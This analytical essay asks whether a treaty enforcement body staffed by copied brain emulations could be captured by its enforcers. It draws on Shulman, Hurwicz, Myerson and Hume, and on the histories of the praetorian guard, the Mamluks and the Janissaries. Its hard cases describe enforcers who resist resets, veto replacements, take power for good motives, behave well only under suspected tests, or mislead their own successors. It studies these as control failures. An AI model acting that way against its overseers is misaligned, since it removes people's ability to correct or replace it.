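# Capture of an emulation-based treaty enforcement body by its own enforcers

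## How copied minds could enforce a treaty

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind as software. Its builders would scan a person's brain in fine detail and make a computer model of it, called an emulation, that would think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, anyone with the file could copy it exactly, and a few writers have asked what governments might do with exact copies of people they trust.

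Two powers that distrust each other may both want to ban a weapon and still fail to agree, because neither will admit the other's inspectors and neither can be sure where a neutral inspector's loyalties lie. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed that copies of carefully tested emulations could do the inspecting and enforcing. The enforcement body they staffed would need enough force to act against its principals, the treaty parties on whose behalf it works, and with that force it could also stop obeying them. The enforcers would have captured the body if their own will prevailed over the principals' lawful orders and the principals could not reverse this.

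### Emulations, templates and clans

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also matches the internal chain of causes that produces this behaviour. Formally, a system in state x(t) at time t takes in inputs I, moves to its next state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the system if it starts from nearly the same state and gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It also emulates the system if its update rule is f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

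*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating and emulating a person with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that it had none. Similarly, an inspector program trained to imitate a trusted officer from her records might match her conduct in every routine case but depart from it in an emergency, when the treaty parties would most need it to act as she would.

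A computer can store the entire state of an emulation's mind at a given moment, so its operators could copy it, speed it up or archive it, none of which is possible with a living official. Hanson (2016) describes how this might work in *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy run by emulations. Writing the stored state into blank hardware creates a second individual with exactly the same memories and mental habits, whose experiences then diverge from the first one's. Faster hardware makes the mind run faster, and Hanson expects the cost to rise in proportion to speed over a range that probably extends at least a million times above and below the human rate. He estimates that storage would be cheap enough for an emulation to save an archive copy every five minutes of its own experienced time.

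An inspector running at a thousand times human speed, which is Hanson's guess at the typical rate, would experience more than two and a half years in one day of its human supervisors' time. Its views could change as much in that day as a human official's could over a posting of two and a half years.

A template is the saved state of one emulation that examiners have vetted and from which operators start working copies. To reset a copy is to end it and put a fresh copy of the template in its place, so that everything the old copy had learned or come to want disappears with it. All the copies that descend from one template make up a clan. (Hanson uses the word a little more widely, for every copy of the same original human. Shulman speaks of lineages.)

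Resetting an emulated enforcer restores its starting point but does not fully determine its later conduct. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that noise and chaotic dynamics in the brain may make emulations behave differently from one another, though always within the range expected of the original person. They also suppose that engineers could build an emulation without understanding the mind in it, using only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. A treaty party could therefore hold the complete file of an enforcer's mind and still be unable to tell whether that enforcer was loyal.

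Human brain emulation remains distant, so all claims about emulated enforcers rest on argument rather than observation. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no team had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even in a worm. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit flies, but the largest volume of human brain imaged at that level of detail is about one cubic millimetre. Proofreaders have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it. After hobbyists connected a new fly wiring diagram to video games in September 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives researchers' estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a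 human one.

### Why a copy might accept its own deletion

Shulman's scheme depends on workers who let others delete them on schedule. He calls a group of such workers a superorganism, meaning related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects economic competition to produce these groups before anyone uses them to enforce a treaty.

People tire, lose interest and get distracted, so their best hour of work is far better than their average one. An employer of emulations could save a worker's state at its peak, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for any job that takes less than about an hour. An emulation that did not mind this arrangement could underbid one that cared mainly about its own continuation, which would try to escape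 it. In a market where wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would decide which emulations could afford to keep running.

Shulman offers more than one reason why an emulation might not mind being deleted, and they need not all hold. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, not personal identity. For them, ending one copy and starting another saved the night before resembles waking with no memory of the previous evening. Others might keep a narrower idea of the self but accept deletion for the sake of a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times, provided that other copies lived on to take up her projects.

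Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer the view that the traveller dies. He acknowledges that the question was about a person's future self, not about a sibling copied from the same source, which is the case that matters for a police force of copies. Answers to a thought experiment are also weak evidence of how a running copy would behave when its term ended. But the scheme needs only a few suitable people, since one willing template can fill every post.

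### From one saved state to a police force

Building the force starts with vetting a single saved state. Every copy begins with the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the original file, so examiners can test some copies and apply what they learn to the rest. Shulman mentions exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Examiners could vet the copies more thoroughly than any human candidate has been vetted, for example by offering a different bribe to each of a thousand copies, none of whom would remember the other offers.

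Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional spells in simulated settings that they cannot tell from reality. He thinks they would become especially loyal and reliable in unusual situations, because they would suspect a test. That suspicion might restrain an enforcer on duty, but it also makes good conduct under examination harder to interpret, since a disloyal copy would have the same reason to behave well.

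Shulman writes that operators could then copy the vetted emulation state billions of times to staff a military, a bureaucracy and a police force that shared one ideology, with up to as many copies as there are other residents in the territory. He notes that the same force could suppress weapons of mass destruction, regulate experiments on emulations, uphold a liberal democratic constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state. Its actions would depend on the template's values and on whoever chose them.

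The copies would also serve short terms, because copies left running would have different experiences and their values might move away from the template's, which is usually called drift. Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state, though he does not say how long a term should last. But a fresh copy would know nothing of the case its predecessor was working on. For ordinary labour, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once a worker has learned what the task requires and starting later copies from that. If this were done with enforcers, each new snapshot would in effect be a new template, and someone would have to repeat the vetting.

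### Joint teams between powers that distrust each other

A force copied from one template can keep order within a single jurisdiction, but it fails between rival states because each government suspects a mind that the other trusts. Shulman considers two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different superorganism, that want to restrict a dangerous technology. Their agreement would fail without inspection.

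Shulman thinks the stakes of such a failure would be unusually high. If emulation labour let an economy double every few weeks, a country with a modest advantage in growth could soon gain military dominance. Deterrence might also weaken. If a first strike would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants, people who care about their own survival would regard that as a disaster. A superorganism could replace the lost members on hardware built with the spoils of war, and on Shulman's account would find the loss no worse than an ordinary round of deletions.

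His answer is to staff the inspectorate with joint teams that include copies from each party's lineage. Each government would then have, inside every team, a mind that it had already chosen to trust with running the state. Shulman does not work through the case of human governments, which would first have to agree on whose brain should represent them. The teams would observe and test everyone in the world for treaty violations, under a set of safeguards:

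- The team runs inside an open-source program that protects the minds in it from tampering. Because the code is open, each party can look for hidden means of altering its own copies.
- All members jointly inspect the sensory feeds that come into the system, which makes it harder for one party's copies to show the others a doctored picture.
- Messages out of the team are short and public. Shulman wants them short so that nobody can hide a code in them, and publication lets every party see what the others' copies send.
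- Each member has an independent way to alert the wider world to a defection, so that a lone dissenter does not need the consent of the team.
- Operators regularly revert the team to its saved states.

Resets keep emulations' values stable within a single country, and in treaty enforcement they also erase the secrets that inspectors learn abroad. An inspector who had searched a country's laboratories and bases would know how to attack it, and no government would willingly admit one who could take that knowledge home. Shulman argues that regular resets remove this fear, because the information could then be used in an attack only to punish a violation.

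Hanson describes a related method for private disputes. An emulation that cannot reveal a secret puts a short-lived copy of itself in a sealed environment with a copy of the emulation it wants to persuade. The two discuss the secret freely, and the only output is a single bit showing whether the second copy agreed. He also imagines short-lived police copies that study private information and report only the legal violations they find. In arms control, this would let a state prove compliance without exposing its designs. Human inspectors cannot guarantee that secrecy because they remember what they have seen.

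Shulman calls his paper a very brief sketch and offers no formal model. His case is strongest on the exchange of information, where each safeguard addresses a specific fear of one of the parties. He does not discuss the harder question of whether the same safeguards would restrain a team whose members had decided to act together.

### From joint teams to a singleton

More powers could join the arrangement by adding their own lineages to the teams and opening their territory on the same terms. Shulman expects emulations to have a strong motive to keep expanding it. In an unregulated world of cheap copies, any group that fell behind in productivity could sink below subsistence, and every group would feel pressure to alter its own minds in ways that raised output but risked insanity or changed values. Over time the population might lose everything that earlier generations had valued. Only an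 authority with worldwide reach could stop this competition, and it would have to form before colonists spread into space beyond anyone's control. Shulman therefore thinks it plausible that emulations would try to solve this coordination problem if they could, and that scaled-up joint enforcement teams could integrate many superorganisms into a global singleton.

He takes the term "singleton" from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves the form of government open, so either a democratic world republic or a dictatorship could qualify. Bostrom sees the main attraction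 of singletons as their shared ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

He also warns of a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, its competitors may overtake it or invade, some of its people can leave, and foreign examples may inspire reformers at home. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no competitors or foreign countries. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might remain stable forever. Shulman accepts a similar trade-off, writing that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, which raises the danger of one with objectionable values but lowers the danger of unrestrained competition.

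The first power in Bostrom's definition is awkward for a treaty enforcement body, because an agency able to defeat every internal threat to its supremacy could treat a principal who overruled it as another threat. Shulman explains in some detail how the enforcers would watch the parties, but says much less about who could overrule the enforcers. His alarms and public messages would alert the outside world that a team had gone wrong, but he does not say what force the outside world would still have by then, or who would carry out the resets if the copies refused them.

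## What counts as capture by the enforcers

Enforcers have captured an enforcement body if they would get their way when they oppose a lawful order from its principals, and the principals could not undo the result without the enforcers' consent. Such an order might be to stop inspecting a country or to make way for copies of another template. An enforcement body can fail its principals in many other ways while remaining under their control.

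One can try this test only on imagined cases. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how elected governments control human armies. In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Desch (1999) judged control by who prevails when soldiers and politicians want different things. On his scale, control is firm when civilians prevail most of the time and weak when the military does, with a coup as the extreme case. He rejected several common signs of healthy relations between the two sides, including the absence of coups, the rarity of quarrels and mutual respect.

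Desch treats control as a matter of degree and does not ask whether civilians could reverse a defeat. That question matters a great deal for emulated enforcers. If inspectors refuse an order and the principals reset them the next day, the inspectors have been insubordinate but have not captured the enforcement body.

Desch admits that disputes can mislead an observer. Either side may exaggerate its demands to bargain. One side may sincerely change its mind, in which case nobody has won. A compromise often obscures the fact that one side won, and civilians who have to bargain with their own soldiers are not firmly in control anyway. The principals of an emulated force could avoid some of these problems by staging disputes during vetting, as long as the copies did not suspect a test, but nobody could safely stage a real loss of control to see whether it was reversible.

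A treaty body also has several principals, so an order is lawful only if it follows the treaty's procedure. If that procedure requires both powers to agree, enforcers who ignore an order from one of them have not captured the body. Desch reports Samuel Huntington's argument that a military gains autonomy when civilian authority is divided, because it can play one group of civilians off against another. Treaty parties are rivals from the start, so their enforcers could gain much freedom without disobeying anyone. They would complete a capture if they could stop the parties from ever agreeing on an order.

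### Failures that fall short of capture

One treaty party might secretly make the enforcers obey it, for instance by tampering with its copies before they joined the teams. The other party would then face a hostile police force, but that force would be serving a government rather than acting for itself. Most of Shulman's proposed safeguards, such as the open-source program and the shared inspection of sensory feeds, address this danger.

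Bribery of single officers is also different from capture. The familiar question about who guards the guards was originally about bribery. In *Satire 6*, Juvenal imagines old friends advising a husband to lock his wife indoors, and asks who will watch the warders, since the wife will start with them. In another version of the lines, the warders accept sex as a bribe, and their own part in the affair keeps them quiet. They never try to run the household. A state with a hidden weapons laboratory might bribe an inspector in a similar way, and the principals could still dismiss him when they found out, unless the bribe had also worked on the other copies in his clan.

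Drift does not always lead to capture either. A copy may grow bored with its work, or come to prefer one country's food and jokes, and still carry out every lawful order.

Refusing an unlawful order is harder to classify. If one party ordered the enforcers to attack the other without the grounds the treaty requires, they would defend their principals' joint authority by refusing. But if only the enforcers judged lawfulness, they could call any unwelcome order unlawful. An exception for refusing unlawful orders is safe only if a court or other institution outside the enforcers' control decides which orders are lawful, and the enforcers would accept a ruling against them.

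Enforcers can also serve a bad mandate faithfully, which is not capture. A force that loyally upheld the permanent totalitarian state that Shulman fears would be an example. Desch makes a similar point about Vietnam, where American commanders had grave reservations about their orders from civilian leaders but obeyed them, and helped bring about a disaster.

### Four harder cases

Suppose a clan discovers both parties preparing to break the treaty and seizes power to save it. Stopping the violations would be ordinary enforcement, because neither party had any authority to cheat. But seizing power would be capture, whatever the motive, because the parties could no longer make the clan stand down, or amend or end the treaty even by a lawful joint decision. The clan would also be acting on its own forecast of what the parties were about to do, and nobody would be left with the power to correct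 it.

A takeover that could save millions of lives would still count as capture, because the term describes who holds power, not whether they were right to take it. Desch thinks that Charles de Gaulle was right to break with the Vichy government in June 1940, but that he also set an unfortunate precedent for later French officers. The precedent might be stronger among copies, since every later copy would inherit the disposition behind a justified takeover from the saved template. If a clan handed power back after the crisis, the capture would have ended by the clan's own choice, and the parties would know that it could take power again.

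A guard might also obey every order only because its principals never dare to give one it dislikes. Someone counting disputes would then conclude that control was perfect, so the test has to include the orders the principals would give if the guard could not hurt them. If those orders would be different, and the principals cannot remove the threat, the enforcers' will already prevails.

Elected governments show a much milder form of this. *Bargaining with the Military* (Payne 2023) describes powerful disincentives for presidents to challenge their armed forces' preferences. *Principals with Agency* (Friend and Weiner 2022) examines two cases in which civilian leaders adopted the military's policy although the president had at first wanted the opposite. The leaders had other credible sources of advice, which suggests they chose to defer and were not forced to. This is not capture, because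 a president who fears a general's popularity can still overrule him and accept the political damage. A government that expected to lose its capital city if it overruled the guard would be in a different position.

A clan can pick its own successors without disobeying anyone. The parties might have good reason to allow it, since experienced enforcers could know best which snapshot of a trained copy to keep. The parties retain control as long as they can veto the choice and install another template. But each generation could favour successors who would resist a veto, and the parties might not find out until they tried to veto a choice.

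The choice of template also matters more than an ordinary appointment. Myerson (2019) argued in *Fundamental theory of institutions* that a full description of a constitution must name the first officeholders as well as the offices, powers and selection procedures, because the first officeholders' expectation of privilege gives them a reason to sustain the rules. He therefore counts the identity of the American founders as part of the American constitution. By the same reasoning, the first template is one of the terms of an enforcement treaty, and a clan that takes over the choice of later templates has begun to rewrite the treaty.

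The definition works least well when the principals no longer exist. If the original governments have lawful successors, the test is whose will would prevail in a dispute with them. Without lawful successors, nobody can issue a lawful order and the test gives no answer, even though the people living under such a body would be no freer than if it had defeated their governments.

Principals might instead survive as dependants who rely on the enforcers for computing hardware, information and protection. *Erosion by Deference* (2021), a study of generals in policymaking, describes how elected officials reduce their own power by deliberately delegating authority to the military to gain popularity, avoid responsibility or placate the officers. Treaty parties could do the same for years while the enforcers obeyed every order. Capture would begin when the parties had handed over so much that they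 would lose any serious disagreement and have no remedy. This could happen without any enforcer planning it, and people might not notice when it did.

### The regress of guards

An obvious precaution is to set a second force to guard the enforcers. This leads to an old argument, with three premises:

1. Anyone with the power to enforce rules can abuse it, so every enforcer needs a guard.
2. A guard must be able to compel the person it watches, so every guard is also an enforcer.
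3. The number of guards is finite.

Guards can watch one another in a circle. If every member of a finite group has a guard from within the group, following the line from each member to its guard eventually leads back to somebody already on the line. The usual conclusion, that the series stops at an unguarded guard who can do as it likes, therefore does not follow unless one also assumes that guards stand in a hierarchy and only watch those below them. Predicting actual abuse requires the further assumption that somebody who can abuse power without punishment will do so.

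Juvenal assumes that the warders can be corrupted. Brennan (2000) says in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* that Juvenal's question is, in a sense, the central normative one for public choice, the branch of economics that studies political institutions. He quotes David Hume's advice that anyone designing the checks in a constitution should suppose that every man is a knave. A designer can follow this rule without believing that most officials are knaves.

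Hurwicz cites a remark in Plato's *Republic* as the optimistic answer to Juvenal. When Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk, his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Plato's wider discussion is less trusting. Socrates wants examiners to watch candidates from childhood and test whether persuasion, pain, pleasure or fear can shake their conviction that they must do what is best for the state. Someone who passes every trial is "a good guardian of himself", so Plato's reply to the regress is that a well-chosen enforcer can also be his own guard.

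In Plato's Republic, Socrates worries that the city's armed helpers, being stronger than the citizens, might become savage masters, like sheepdogs that attack the flock. Glaucon says that their education has surely prevented this, but Socrates refuses to affirm it. In addition to selecting guardians carefully, he would forbid them to own anything beyond necessities, keep locked houses, or have gold and silver, because guardians who acquired land and money would become the citizens' enemies. An emulated guardian would have little use for land, but it might want its own computing hardware.

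Shulman's vetting resembles Plato's but has the large advantage that every enforcer could start from the exact state that passed. Plato's examiners had to hope that a man who passed at thirty would be the same man at fifty. Neither method includes a trial of how a candidate behaves when it really is the strongest party and knows that nobody is testing it.

### Hurwicz on legal and illegal moves

Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, restates Juvenal's problem in game-theoretic terms. He describes an institution's rules as a mechanism, which consists of the strategies open to each participant and a function that links every combination of strategies to a physical outcome. The rules list only legal strategies, but people can also choose illegal ones, which have consequences too. Hurwicz calls the game that includes both kinds the "true game".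 In an enforcement treaty, the legal strategies might be to search, report and submit to a reset. In the true game, an enforcer could also forge a report or seize the computers it runs on.

Hurwicz used this distinction against the claim that some rules enforce themselves. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing only his own strategy, so some economists inferred that such an arrangement needs no police. Hurwicz replied that they had compared only legal strategies, and that a player who can't gain by switching to another legal strategy may still gain by cheating. In his account, enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He thought it too strict to require this whatever other people do, because even a normally law-abiding person may not profit from obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

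Myerson turned this into a formal condition. Let C_i be the legal strategies of player i, let D_i be the larger set that includes the illegal ones, and let U_i be the player's payoff. The rules are enforceable if, for every player i, every combination c_-i of legal strategies by the others, and every illegal strategy d_i in D_i, there is a legal strategy c_i in C_i such that

U_i(c_i, c_-i) > U_i(d_i, c_-i).

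In words, each player does best by obeying the rules as long as everyone else obeys them.

Many sets of rules could meet this condition in the same society, so which one holds depends on what people expect of one another. Myerson's example is a written constitution. Anyone could write a rival one and act on it, and officials would punish this as treason, but only because people agree about which document counts. An emulated enforcer might likewise obey the treaty largely because it expected the others to obey. Myerson's condition covers only one rule-breaker at a time, so an enforcement body could satisfy it completely and still have no protection against a clan whose copies all disobeyed together.

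Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too gloomy, since we can see that people mostly keep many rules. He described several ways enforcement can work without an infinite series of guards. One is a physical device that needs no guard, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. He considered such devices perhaps the least important of his replies. They could matter more for enforcers made of software, which cannot act without hardware and electricity, but somebody would have to control the off switch.

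He put more weight on people he called "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or prestige to restrain lower-level guardians. He thought such people might be rare but did exist, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. He read Glaucon as assuming that all guardians were intervenors. Choosing a template for its integrity would be an attempt to mass-produce intervenors. The parties would still be relying on one judgement of character, made before the template's copies held any power.

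His other main reply was elective office. Voters can throw out corrupt supervisors, which gives supervisors a selfish reason to discipline corrupt police. Self-interest can also work without elections. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own superiors. Unelected higher judicial officials ran a sting operation and had the culprits arrested, which advanced the officials' careers.

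In these examples the people at the top can enforce their decisions. An arrested official stays under arrest, and a supervisor who loses an election leaves office. An enforcement body would itself hold the force that normally makes defeated officials leave. Hurwicz's replies are therefore convincing about bribery, which was Juvenal's subject, but less convincing about guards who are stronger than the people who appointed them.

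Monitoring can also run in a circle. Hurwicz imagines three guards. The first watches a treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Every guard is therefore watched without an endless series of guards. He adds that the circle works if watching someone is enough to make them truthful, which is a large assumption.

Myerson found that such a circle of guards becomes a ruling faction whose members trust one another's verdicts. A guard who monitors a colleague must also judge how well that colleague monitors others, so each guard needs to know about the conduct of the whole group, and some collective judgement seems unavoidable. The faction solves the regress but excludes the treaty parties, who are its principals. Its members could deal honestly with one another for decades while all of them ignored those principals, which would be capture. Rival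 clans with reasons to distrust each other might make a safer circle than a single faction.

### Opinion as the last guard

Hume gave a different account of where the series of guards ends. In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed, who outnumber their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he must have led his "praetorian bands, like men, by their opinion". On this view, the last guard obeys because of what its members believe, since no stronger force stands behind it.

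Hume uses "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that a government is useful and as good as any other they could easily set up, that the rulers have a right to power, or that existing property rights are just. He treats fear and the hope of reward as secondary. A tyrant can hurt few people by himself, so anyone who fears him must already suppose that others will obey him. Myerson makes a similar point about shared expectations. If Hume is right, the principals of an enforcement body could hold less force than their enforcers and still keep control, as long as the enforcers still thought them entitled to it.

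A human ruler has to keep earning that belief. With a template, the treaty parties might earn it once and restore it with every reset. An enforcer would then be harder to win over, since a rival paymaster or a persuasive general would have only one short term to change its mind. But the need to keep the guard's good opinion also restrained rulers, who could lose their soldiers' support by governing badly enough. Principals whose guards began each term equally loyal would have less to fear from their own misconduct, which would also make a tyranny easier to maintain.

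Fixed opinions could also go out of date. Suppose operators save a template in the year two governments sign a treaty, and a revolution replaces one of those governments ten years later. A fresh copy would start work with a ten-year-old view of who has the right to command it. It might refuse lawful orders from the new government out of sincere loyalty to the old one. If the parties could not overrule it, this would be capture, even though the enforcer's values had never changed. Examiners could reduce the danger by choosing a person loyal to the treaty's procedures regardless of who held office.

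Even a reset does not fix everything Hume meant by opinion, because much of opinion is belief about current events. A copy with stable values still depends on its briefing to learn who governs, what the parties have done and whether an order is genuine. If serving enforcers briefed their own replacements, they could turn a loyal copy against its principals by telling it that the principals had betrayed the treaty.

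## Guards that became rulers

The praetorian bands in Hume's essay guarded the Roman emperors for more than three centuries. In that time they killed several emperors and once sold the throne. No emulated guard exists, so the closest record of enforcers overpowering their principals is the history of the praetorians and of two later corps of slave soldiers. This history is evidence about people, and it applies to copies only where the same causes would operate.

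### The praetorian guard

Augustus, the first emperor, kept probably nine cohorts of 500 men to protect himself and his new system of government. *The Role and Character of the Praetorian Guard and the Praetorian Prefecture* (Kerr, 1991) describes how he made them inconspicuous. Only three cohorts stayed in Rome, while the others lived in nearby towns, and the men guarding his palace wore togas over their swords. In 2 BC he put the guard under prefects, whom he chose because they were trustworthy and depended on him.

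His successor Tiberius let the prefect Sejanus bring all the cohorts together in one camp at the edge of Rome in about AD 23. Kerr suggests that Tiberius did this to make the guard safer, because he feared that many guardsmen sympathised with Agrippina, the widow of a popular general, and they could hide disloyalty less easily in barracks than in scattered lodgings. Sejanus also gradually replaced officers he suspected with men he had vetted. These precautions created a new danger, because the only large body of troops near the palace now had a single base and a single commander, who had chosen its officers. Tiberius was too busy to supervise the guard himself. When he had Sejanus killed in 31, the guardsmen did not defend their prefect and each received ten gold pieces for standing aside, but the camp remained.

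Ten years later some officers of the guard murdered the emperor Caligula, and senators talked of restoring the Republic. A guardsman named Gratus found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding behind a curtain. The soldiers took him to their camp, where he promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. They proclaimed him emperor, and the Senate gave way. Kerr thinks that the soldiers had little choice, because a republic might not have needed them, but that the money secured their loyalty. The soldiers chose who would give the orders from then on without disobeying an emperor, because there was none at the time.

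The price of the guard's support kept rising. Augustus left each guardsman 1,000 sesterces in his will. In 68 the prefect Nymphidius Sabinus persuaded the guard to desert Nero by promising each man 30,000 in the name of Galba, a rival claimant. Galba refused to pay, saying he recruited soldiers and did not buy them. In January 69 the guard killed him and proclaimed Otho emperor, and Otho let the soldiers choose their own prefects.

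On 28 March 193, a group of Praetorian guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for three months and had promised each guardsman 3,000 denarii (12,000 sesterces). The guard then auctioned the empire from its camp. According to de la Bédoyère's *The Praetorian Guard*, the bidders were Sulpicianus, the prefect of the city, and a senator called Didius Julianus. The historian Cassius Dio, who was in Rome at the time, called the auction "a most disgraceful business". Julianus won and reigned for nine weeks.

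The armies on the Danube preferred Septimius Severus, a provincial governor, who marched on Rome and tricked the praetorians into coming out of their camp unarmed. He dismissed them all and filled the guard with men from his own legions. The new guards served Severus loyally, but after his death they murdered the emperor Elagabalus in 222, later killed their prefect Ulpian in front of the next emperor, and killed the co-emperors Pupienus and Balbinus in 238. Severus had replaced every member of the guard but left it in the same camp, with the same access to the palace. The later killings suggest that the guard's position was at least as much to blame as the men who served in it.

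Vitellius had tried a similar replacement in 69, when he dismissed Otho's guardsmen and recruited 16 new cohorts, largely from the German legions that supported him. His new guard refused to let him abdicate when he was losing the civil war, which led to a destructive battle in Rome. The dismissed men joined his rival Vespasian and led the attack on their old camp.

Abolishing the guard was harder still. In 306 the emperor Galerius ordered it disbanded, and the praetorians responded by proclaiming Maxentius emperor. Constantine defeated and killed him at the Milvian Bridge in 312, sent the surviving guardsmen to distant parts of the empire, and demolished their camp. Severus and Constantine succeeded because they had armies that the guard did not control.

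### How many emperors the guard killed

It is much harder to say how many emperors the guard killed than how many died violently. The engineer Joseph Saleh found that 62 per cent of the 69 rulers of the unified empire up to 395 died violently (reported by Georgia Tech, 2020). *Causes of Death among the Caesars* (2005) covers the western emperors up to 476 and classes 39 of 77 as murdered or executed. Both periods continue long after Constantine abolished the guard. Saleh's figure includes every kind of violent death, and the other study sorts killings by method, such as sword or poison, without counting those by guardsmen.

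The fan-written Historica Wiki's *Praetorian Guard* lists ten emperors killed by the guard, and other lists reach thirteen. Six of the ten are fairly secure: Caligula, Galba, Pertinax, Elagabalus, Pupienus and Balbinus. The other four are Didius Julianus, Maximinus Thrax, Gordian III and Aurelian. The Senate had condemned Julianus before a soldier killed him, and a mixed force that included praetorians killed Maximinus. Ancient accounts disagree about how Gordian died. The list also leaves out Caracalla, whose prefect Macrinus arranged his murder and succeeded him. Good sources on the guard become scarce after 238, so there may be further cases from its last seventy years.

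The guard killed six to thirteen emperors in 338 years, or one every 26 to 56 years. It also proclaimed or chose at least six: Claudius, Otho, Didius Julianus, Severus Alexander, Gordian III and Maxentius. These figures are rough, and the number of killings depends on whether one blames the whole guard for a plot by its prefect or a few officers.

### Mamluks and Janissaries

In Egypt the sultan's guards took the throne. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought young Kipchak Turks from the steppe, trained them as soldiers and freed them. These soldiers, called mamluks, were attractive because they had no family or faction in Egypt to compete with their loyalty to the sultan. Al-Salih died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt. His son Turanshah arrived from a distant posting and began to promote his own followers over his father's mamluks, who killed him on 2 May 1250. They made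 al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, sultan, and then replaced her with one of their own commanders. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The mamluks kept the corps going by continuing to buy boys abroad, since their own freeborn sons could not normally join it. Several sultans tried to found dynasties, but the throne usually passed to another powerful mamluk. In 1382 the Circassian mamluks, who came from the Caucasus, displaced the line of sultans that the Turkish mamluks had established. In 1498 troops killed one sultan and chose Abu Sa'id Qansuh to replace him, then drove him out two years later. The corps kept a firm hold on the state even though none of its members was safe. Its victims outside the corps gained little from these quarrels, because the winner was always another mamluk.

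The Ottoman sultans founded the Janissaries, their household infantry, in the fourteenth century and for a long time recruited them by taking boys from Christian families. The corps grew from fewer than 8,000 men in 1484 to about 135,000 on the rolls in 1826, by which time many members had trades and families and had enrolled their sons. Janissaries repeatedly deposed sultans. They killed Osman II in 1622 after he planned a new army to replace them, and in 1703 they removed Mustafa II in favour of his brother. In 1807 Janissary rebels helped overthrow Selim III, who was building a European-style force called the New Order.

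Each time the Janissaries deposed a sultan, they replaced him with another member of the Ottoman dynasty, and they never tried to rule in their own name. For long periods they needed only a veto over military reform. Mahmud II ended that veto on 15 June 1826, after securing other troops and the support of religious leaders. He crushed the Janissaries' revolt, executed thousands of them and abolished the corps.

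An enforcer's veto counts as capture if the principals cannot overcome it. Selim had the authority to raise new regiments, but the Janissaries prevailed. An enforcement body could likewise stop both treaty governments from introducing another template. Few outsiders would notice, because the governments would remain in office and the body would still perform all its inspections.

The Mamluks probably went further than the other two corps because they faced less resistance. The surviving princes of al-Salih's family fought them from Syria and lost. The praetorians, who numbered about 15,000 at their peak, had to contend with the much larger legions on the frontiers. The Janissaries were strong enough in the capital to choose the sultan, but Ottoman subjects were unlikely to accept one from outside the dynasty.

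### What the guards had in common

All three corps held most of the organised force near the ruler. In Rome and Istanbul, a ruler could call on other troops only if they were close enough or he had time to raise them. A treaty enforcement body could have a much wider monopoly on force, since its task might include disarming everyone else. Augustus's scattered cohorts suggest spreading the copies over several countries as a precaution. But distance made it harder for Roman soldiers to plot, and it would do little to hinder software that could communicate freely. The tight limits that Shulman places on messages from his joint teams would therefore have to hinder plotting instead.

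A second shared condition was that the guards thought of themselves as a corps with interests of its own, though some were less united than others. Kerr stresses that praetorian officers and ordinary soldiers wanted different things, and that the men came from varied regions and classes. In 69 the soldiers warned Otho against their own tribunes and killed some officers they suspected. Kerr thinks their unity that year may have come from shared guilt over Galba's murder and fear of punishment, and he finds no political programme behind it. A clan would start with far more in common than any Roman cohort, including the same childhood memories. But being alike does not by itself give people a common cause. Copies of a devoted public servant might all identify with the treaty and feel no closer to one another than colleagues do.

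Control of recruitment mattered more for keeping power than for seizing it. The emperors still controlled entry to the guard when it made Claudius emperor, and al-Salih had personally bought the men who killed his son. But by buying boys, the Mamluks could rule for more than 250 years without depending on any other family, and Janissaries who enrolled their sons gave the next generation a reason to defend the corps. Copies need no recruits, so the equivalent is control over the template and over who may start copies from it. A clan without that control could still seize power, but it would depend on someone else for every reset, while a clan that had it could replace its losses indefinitely.

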